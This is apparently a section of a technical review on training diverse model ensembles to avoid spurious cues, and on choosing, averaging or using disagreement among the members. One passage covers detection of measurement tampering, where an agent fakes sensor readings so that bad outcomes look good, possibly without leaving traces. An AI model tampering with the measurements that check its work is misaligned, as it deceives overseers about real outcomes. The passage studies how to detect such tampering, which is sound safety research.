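| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

The extra members brought no meaningful improvement. On Waterbirds-CC, the third, fourth and fifth D-BAT models each reached only about 45%. DivDis got worse with more heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect this happens because the penalty is an average over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so each pair has very little influence on training. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

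Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad criticise DivDis and D-BAT for learning only two models, which could not cover the four blocks of the collages, and say that real image datasets seem to contain many more than two predictive features. On Camelyon17, the accuracy of their best classifier kept rising until they had trained about 10 to 14 classifiers, close to their estimate of 12 independent ways in which the data varied. Picking the best of a larger set always helps a little by chance, but chance cannot explain much of this gain, because classifiers that differed only in their seeds had almost identical accuracy.

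These results are compatible because the methods add members in different ways. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained only linear classifiers on frozen features, which limits the possible rules. They also required each classifier to respond to a different direction of natural variation. Benoit and colleagues tested two methods that compare only predictions. Neither method gained anything from extra members, but the data could still have contained features that both failed to find.

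Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also suggest a way to tell when an ensemble has too many members. In their experiments, the training loss of some models stayed high while others trained normally. The number of models that fit the labels might indicate how many distinct rules are available, but they have not tested this thoroughly.

Disagreement training can also work on much larger datasets. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts it to ImageNet, where developers may have no separate set of unfamiliar images. The paper reports better accuracy on three test sets of unusual or altered images.

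### The best network depends on the unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues also showed that changing only the unlabelled data can reverse which of two networks does better. They compared ResNet18, a small convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. The intended task was to separate two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. They used labellings that Atanov and colleagues had discovered to prepare two spurious rules, one suited to the MLP and the other to ResNet18.

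The training set contained about 12,000 images on which both spurious rules matched the correct label. Standard training should therefore lead each network to its own preferred rule. The researchers then prepared two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images. In the first, the MLP's preferred rule was wrong on every image and ResNet18's was wrong on half. In the second, the roles were reversed. They trained D-BAT with each network on each set and repeated the experiment with a ViT in place of the MLP.

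| Rule that is wrong on every unlabelled image | MLP or ViT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's preferred rule (paired with the MLP) | 55.4% | 77.0% |
| The ViT's preferred rule | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| ResNet18's preferred rule (paired with the ViT) | 68.1% | 79.0% |

This is because the mix rate depends on which spurious rule the first model learns. In the first unlabelled set, every image is a conflict input for an MLP that follows the rule it tends to learn, so the mix rate is 100%, which is ideal for D-BAT. For ResNet18, the same set has a mix rate of 50%, at which D-BAT does badly. The advantage shifted gradually from the MLP to ResNet18 as one unlabelled set was gradually changed into the other. A developer who has measured the mix rate for one network therefore can't assume that it holds for another.

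The experiment is deliberately artificial. The researchers replaced some of the spurious labels with the networks' own predictions to make each rule suit its network better. The high scores are also weak evidence that the second model learned the intended classes, because the test images came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. When the first model is wrong on all the test images, a second model can score well just by contradicting it. Benoit and colleagues ran this test only with D-BAT, although they expect DivDis to show a similar dependence.

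They suggest that future ensembles could give each member a different architecture or pretraining, but they did not test this.

### Choosing the biases by hand

A developer can also make members differ by restricting the information each one can use. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry call such a restriction a feature prior in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021). They trained edge-based models on images reduced to outlines with the Canny and Sobel edge detectors. For texture-based models, they used a version of BagNet, a network that classifies images from small patches without using their arrangement.

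They first trained models on 100 labelled images per class from STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and measured how strongly two models' correct predictions on the test images were correlated. The correlation was 0.55 for two standard networks with different seeds and 0.21 for a Canny model and a BagNet. Averaging the outputs of the Canny model and the BagNet gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the two standard networks, even though the individual models were about equally accurate.

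Jain and colleagues then tested two datasets in which the spurious cue correlated completely with the label in the labelled images. In the first, they gave each STL-10 class its own colour tint in the labelled images but left the unlabelled and test images unchanged. In the second, a CelebA task, gender was the intended feature and hair colour the spurious cue, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The labelled images showed only blond women and non-blond men, while the unlabelled images contained all four combinations in equal proportions.

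They used the unlabelled images in two ways. In self-training, a model labels these images itself and continues training on the labels it is most confident about. In co-training, an edge-based and a texture-based model do this together:

1. Each model labels all the unlabelled images.
2. The program collects each model's most confident labels in a shared pool. If the models disagree about an image, both labels can go in.
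3. Both models continue training on the original labelled images and the pool.
4. The program repeats these steps 20 times, adding 5% of the unlabelled images each time.

| Model | Tinted STL-10: labelled images only | Self-training | Co-training | CelebA: labelled images only | Self-training | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 17.6% | – | 67.1% | 71.6% | – |
| Edge-based (Canny) | 56.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 80.9% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
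| Texture-based (BagNet) | 13.1% | 13.5% | 55.3% | 69.4% | 64.9% | 91.4% |

On the tinted images, the standard and texture-based models barely beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The edge-based Canny model could not detect the tint and reached 56.0% without any unlabelled images. Co-training improved the texture-based model by about 42 points because the edge-based model's labels contradicted the tint, but it improved the edge-based model only a little.

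On CelebA, both models improved, so the texture-based one must also have contributed something useful. A new standard network trained on the final shared labels reached 92.0% accuracy overall and 79.4% on its weakest group, blond men. After self-training, a standard network reached 47.1% on its weakest group, women with other hair colours. But a network trained on the Canny model's labels alone reached 77.3% on its weakest group, so most of the improvement over self-training came from choosing a model that could not easily detect hair colour.

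DivDis and D-BAT train models to differ, whereas co-training starts with models that already differ because of their inputs or architecture and makes them more alike. Co-training still works best with unlabelled images that break the correlation. When the unlabelled CelebA images had the same complete correlation as the labelled ones, the final network reached only 78.5%, slightly less than the Canny model trained on labelled images alone.

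This approach also requires some idea of what the spurious cue might be. Edge detection worked on both datasets because it removes most colour information. It would probably not help with the chest X-rays, where the spurious cue is a thin drain with clear edges. Removing information can also lower accuracy when there is no planted cue. On ImageNet, a standard network reached 60.3%, a Sobel model 51.9% and a BagNet 52.6%. Yunis raises a related concern about changing the training data by hand. Masking the background might work for cows on grass, but it is not clear what to mask in a general task such as language modelling.

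## Choosing a member, averaging them, or using their disagreement as a warning

After training, a developer has several models that sometimes give different answers to the same photograph. The two-stage methods are designed for the developer to choose one model and discard the rest. The developer can also average their outputs, or run them all and ask a person to check any photograph on which they disagree. An ensemble that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

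### Labels and maps that identify the right member

Under complete correlation, labels from the training distribution cannot be used to choose the right member, because "follow *c*" and "follow *s*" both score 100% on them. Relying on these labels can even lead to a worse choice. Daniels and colleagues found that ACE models with a lower loss on held-out training data tended to make more errors on the new data. A total loss that also covered the unlabelled inputs tracked ACE's test accuracy almost perfectly, so it is useful for choosing training settings. But it is a single number for both heads, so it cannot be used to identify which head follows the animal.

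Lee and colleagues suggest collecting labels for the inputs that the heads dispute most. For each unlabelled input *x*, the program adds up the differences between the heads' predictions,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ⱼ(*x*)|.

A person labels the *m* inputs with the highest totals, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. Most of the DivDis experiments used 16 such labels. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, one label was enough to find the better head, compared with about 32 when the images were chosen at random.

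A little algebra explains the difference. With two members and two classes, both members are right or both are wrong on every input where they agree. If they dispute a share *d* of the inputs, and the first member is right on a share *a* of those, its accuracy is higher by

*d*(2*a* − 1).

Labels for inputs on which the members agree don't help choose between them. If the members disagree on 10% of photographs, a random sample of ten labeled photographs will include none of these about a third of the time, even though labeling just one of them would settle the choice.

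Labelling randomly chosen inputs has a practical advantage, since it can be done before training starts. It also gives a representative sample. The inputs that members disagree on most may be unusual in some other way, such as being badly blurred, and then the labels show which member is better on blurred photographs. Drawing at random from all the inputs that members disagree on would reduce this risk but require a few more labels.

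For random labels, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. Let *N* be the number of heads and Δ the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best. To select the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true value. If no head's measured error is off by more than Δ/2, the best head comes out ahead. The table shows the number of labels for a 95% chance of success.

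| Gap between the two best heads | 2 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 36 | 63 |
| 10 points | 877 | 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 88,000 | about 157,000 |

The bound on the number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of heads, but it quadruples when the gap halves. It is also conservative. In the running example with a mix rate of 50%, the gap is 50 points, but five random labels include a conflict input 97% of the time, and "follow *c*" is never wrong on such an input. When the gap is very small, a developer who picks the second-best head loses very little.

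Lee and colleagues compared this use of labels with two ways of training on them, using Waterbirds-CC and one of the CelebA-CC tasks. The first added the newly labelled images to the training set and trained in the standard way. The second, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a standard network and then refitted only its last layer to a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128, and needed far fewer labels even when the images to label were chosen at random.

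Choosing between two finished rules should take less information than learning a new one. But DivDis again used unlabelled images that the other methods did not, so the experiment shows how far unlabelled images can replace labels more than it shows that four labels are generally enough. Once the developer has found the better head, more labels don't improve it, though refitting can still benefit from them.

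Attribution maps let a person choose a head without new labels. The maps show which part of a training image each head responds to, and the person keeps the head that responds to the right part. On the MNIST-CIFAR pairs, Lee and colleagues checked six more training images and found them as clear as the first, with one head responding to the digit and the other to the vehicle. They suggest automating this check by using the object outlines that already exist for datasets such as ImageNet. Maps would not help when the spurious cue is a hospital's distinctive stain, because the stain colours the tumour too.

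### Scores that use test labels to choose

Many of the published accuracies do not account for the problem of choosing a member, because the researchers used labels for the test data or similar data to decide which member to report.

| Source | How the researchers chose the reported member |
|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues | Best of up to 96 members on each test set |
| Benoit and colleagues | Often the best member on the test set |
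| Lee and colleagues, collages | Best head for each of the four test sets |
| Lee and colleagues, most other tasks | Best head on 16 labelled inputs from the new setting |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Better model on labelled validation data, in which the planted cue was random for the digit datasets |
| Daniels and colleagues | Both heads reported, with test labels deciding which head belonged to which feature |

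This matters little with two members that behave very differently, because a handful of labels would lead to the same choice. It matters more with large ensembles, partly because the best member may score well by luck. If 32 members guess independently, the best of them will score about 60% on a test set of 100 images. On 10,000 images it will score only about 51%, so luck cannot explain the large gains on the collages.

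The number of labels needed to find the best member is a bigger concern. On PACS, the best of Teney and colleagues' 64 members was 1.3 points more accurate than the average member. Its lead over the second-best member can't have been much larger than that, so by the bound above, identifying it reliably would take about 90,000 labeled examples chosen at random. The number actually needed may be far lower, but a developer with 16 labels should expect an accuracy closer to the average member's 82.9% than to the best member's reported 84.2%.

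On the collages, the best scores also come from different members, so a developer would have to decide which block matters before deploying one.

### When the task itself identifies the member

Sometimes a developer knows enough about the task to choose a head without new labels. In the measurement tampering task, *c* is the real outcome and *s* is whether all the measurements look good. In the datasets that Daniels and colleagues used, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the right head should be the one that predicts a bad outcome whenever the two heads disagree.

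This also makes the first stage easier, because a good outcome with bad measurements (*c* = 1 and *s* = 0) does not occur. On the other three combinations, the rule "*c* and *s*" gives the same answers as *c*, so it is always right. In the cow and camel example, it was right on only 75% of photographs.

Daniels and colleagues tested two small language models, one on the Diamond in a Vault dataset and the other on Generated Stories. They measured the AUC for separating real successes from fake ones on test sets with equal numbers of each. The best existing method scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE nearly matched it on the first dataset but fell short on the second, where ACE's lead over DivDis was largest. ACE and DivDis both beat two simpler baselines, one that learned only from trusted examples and one that predicted whether all the measurements would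 look good.

The best existing method looks for untrusted examples in which some measurements look good and others bad, and trains a classifier to separate these from trusted examples. It depends on agents sometimes tampering with only some of the measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like ACE, which don't use individual measurements, could be useful against an agent capable enough to never leave traces of a failed attempt.

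Daniels and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with those from other papers. The benchmark's developers had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same best method, and Daniels and colleagues suspect that random initialisation and the order of the training data explain most of the difference, which is about ten points on Generated Stories. The selection rule also depends on tampering always going in one direction. If a broken sensor made a good outcome look bad, the heads could disagree in the opposite direction, and choosing the more pessimistic answer would be a mistake.

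### Why an average can be right when its members are wrong

Averaging avoids the choice. Suppose that three members each misclassify 30% of inputs and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

The vote's error rate is therefore 21.6%. If all three members follow the same cue, they are wrong on the same inputs and the error rate stays at 30%. It also stays at 30% if only two members share a cue, because those two always decide the vote.

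Independent errors help here because each member is right more than half the time. If each of three members were wrong on 60% of inputs, the majority vote would be wrong on 64.8%. With two classes, all wrong votes go to the same answer, but with more classes they can be split among several.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) build a theory on this in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their example, two models classify cows, camels and dogs. Both partly use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. In training, grass was associated with cows and brown fur with camels. The test photograph shows a dog with brown fur on grass.

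| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models is right even though each model is wrong on its own. Both models respond to the shape in the same way, but their spurious cues favor different wrong answers, so averaging weakens the effect of those cues.

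In the general version, a model adds up points from its features. An intended feature always adds a point to the correct class. A spurious cue does the same in training, but after deployment its point goes to one of the three classes at random with probability *p*. Lin and colleagues consider two models that share no features, each with two intended features and three spurious cues. At *p* = 0.9, each cue supports the correct class only 40% of the time.

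A single model is wrong if all three of its cues support the same wrong class. It also ties, and is wrong half the time, if two cues support one wrong class and the third supports the other. This gives an accuracy of

1 − 5(*p*/3)³ ≈ 86.5%.

The average of the two models has four intended features and six cues, so a clear error requires at least five cues to support the same wrong class. Its accuracy is 97.3%. Simulations by Lin and colleagues gave 86.6% and 97.4%. (Their main text prints a formula for the single model that would give 91.9%, which doesn't match their own simulations.)

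For models with many features, they show that accuracy rises with a single quantity. If a model has *a* intended features and *b* spurious cues, this is

[(1 − *p*)*b* + *a*] / √*b*.

For the average of two models that share *o* spurious cues, it becomes

[(1 − *p*)(*b*₁ + *b*₂) + *a*₁ + *a*₂] / √(*b*₁ + *b*₂ + 2*o*).

For two models of the same size that share no cues, the second quantity is √2 times the first. If they share all their cues, the two quantities are equal and averaging has no benefit.

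To test this, Lin and colleagues made two versions of the handwritten digits. In one, each image has 32 colour patches, each with its own code linking colours to digits. In the other, all the patches show the same cue. In the test images, each cue takes a random colour with probability *p*. The table shows accuracy at *p* = 0.8 for independently trained networks.

| Networks in the average | 32 different cues | One cue |
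|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

The right-hand column nearly matches the score of a rule that uses only colour. The colour is still correct in 20% of images and matches by chance in another 8%. With one cue, sixteen networks do no better than one because they all follow that cue.

The gain in the left-hand column is real, but it does not mean the networks learned the digit. A rule that ignored the digit and counted all 32 patches equally would be right on roughly nine images in ten, because the patches fail independently and each still points to the correct digit more often than to any other. In practice, cues may well fail together. A new hospital can bring a different scanner, staining and patients at once, and averaging over those three cues would then help much less.

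### Evidence from a large image model

Lin and colleagues first noticed the effect in WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet. They tested both models and the averaged one on ImageNet and on five sets of altered or unusual images.

On all five unusual sets, the averaged network correctly classified a substantial share of images that both originals got wrong. Some of this could be random, so Lin and colleagues subtracted the images that both originals got right and the average got wrong, about 0.5% of each dataset. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects, the remaining share was larger than the average's whole 1.1-point gain over the better original. The average must therefore have done slightly worse than the better original on images that only one original got right.

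They attribute this loss to overconfidence. On one of the sets, the ImageNet-trained version was right on only 37% of images, yet gave its chosen class an average probability of over 70%. In an average, such an overconfident model outweighs a less confident one even when the less confident one is right. Their remedy, BANG, makes the ImageNet-trained version less confident before averaging. It uses label smoothing, which replaces a target of 1 with something like 0.8 and spreads the rest over the other classes, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

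| Model | ImageNet | Average over the five unusual sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Trained further on ImageNet | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| The same, with label smoothing and Mixup | 82.9% | 56.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Averaging brought the largest gain, 4.9 points over the better original, and BANG added another 1.9. Label smoothing and Mixup make the second version more accurate as well as less confident, but most of BANG's advantage seems to come from the lower confidence, because dividing that version's weights by a constant brought the ordinary average almost up to BANG's level.

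These results concern averaged weights, not averaged outputs. In Lin and colleagues' model, a feature that both networks learned counts four times as much as an unshared one when the weights are averaged, but twice as much when the outputs are averaged. Averaging weights is therefore better than averaging outputs if the networks share more of their intended features than of their spurious cues. Lin and colleagues conjecture that this is common. Weight averaging also requires the networks to start from the same pretrained weights, since averaging the weights of networks trained from separate random starts often gives accuracy close to guessing.

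### When averaging dilutes the good member

Lin and colleagues' formula also shows when averaging hurts. Again at *p* = 0.9, a model with 5 intended features and 20 spurious cues scores 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other spurious cues and no intended features lowers the score to 1.42. If the partner has even one intended feature, the average scores 1.58, very slightly better than the first model alone.

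When disagreement training succeeds, it tends to produce one member that follows the animal and another that follows only the background. Suppose that, for a photo of a cow on sand, the first member gives "cow" a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.05. The average is 0.425, so the ensemble predicts "camel". When the two members disagree, the average follows the more confident one, which is often the member with the easier cue.

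Pagliardini and colleagues measured both options for ensembles of two.

| Dataset | Standard training, one model | Standard training, average | D-BAT, better model | D-BAT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled data from the test hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabelled data from another hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |

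Averaging lowers D-BAT's score by one to three points, but the average still beats both forms of standard training. A developer who cannot collect labels to choose a member might accept that loss. These are fairly mild cases, though, because the first model was already right on at least 80% of the test images. The loss can be much larger when one member depends almost entirely on the cue. On Jain and colleagues' tinted photographs, an average scored 44.3%, while its better member scored 57.3%.

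On Office-Home, where no single cue seems to dominate, averaging helped both D-BAT and standard training. The members' mistakes there are probably closer to the independent errors in the voting example.

### Disagreement as a warning

The third use is to judge whether to trust the ensemble's answer, without deciding which rule is right. A common measure of the ensemble's uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can be high even when each member is confident. If one member gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. If both give 0.99, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

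Pagliardini and colleagues tested this first with networks that separate handwritten zeros from ones. They took an image of each digit and mixed them as

*t* × (one) + (1 − *t*) × (zero),

with *t* between −1 and 2. Only *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 give real digits, so a good ensemble should be confident there and unsure elsewhere. Ordinary ensembles of two networks were unsure only near the point where the answer switches from zero to one. Below 0 and above 1 they were confident, and their entropy hardly varied between runs, a sign that the members were extending the same rule in the same way. D-BAT ensembles, which had learned to disagree on the digits 2 to 9, were unsure in those regions too. All the ensembles classified about 99% of real digits correctly.

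Uncertainty varied a lot between D-BAT runs. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that the training did not target these images and that members can differ in many ways. Although such ensembles flag strange inputs on average, a developer could not count on any one of them to flag a given input.

For the second test, they trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these unfamiliar images a probability above 0.9 for some class. So did MC-Dropout, which makes repeated predictions with one network while switching off random neurons. Most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. Its lower confidence came with little loss of accuracy on the five familiar classes, where ordinary ensembles scored 92%, D-BAT 91.2% and MC-Dropout 90.4%. However, CIFAR-100 images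 look much like the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images on which D-BAT's networks were trained to disagree, so inputs that are unfamiliar in other ways would be a harder test.

Using disagreement as a warning requires less of the members than choosing one of them does. The ensemble that pairs "*c* and *s*" with "*c* or *s*" contains no rule worth choosing, but it works exactly as well for warnings as the ensemble that pairs *c* with *s*, because in both the members disagree on the conflict inputs and nowhere else. Diverse predictions are enough for a warning, whatever features produce them. But someone still has to deal with the flagged inputs, which at a mix rate of 50% are half of all photographs.

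Disagreement between members is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If two members disagree on 20% of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. Agreement puts no upper limit on their error rates. Members that all rely on the background will agree, with high confidence, that every cow on sand is a camel. Someone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will trust the ensemble most where the shared cue is strongest.

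By D-BAT's worst-case argument, if some rule is right on both the training data and the new inputs, a thorough search that found no contrary rule would be evidence that the first model is right. In practice, the search is a training run with a limited network, a chosen weight α and a particular set of unlabelled inputs. If none of those inputs shows a cow on sand, training does not push the second model to stop relying on the background, and the two models will agree whether or not the first is right.
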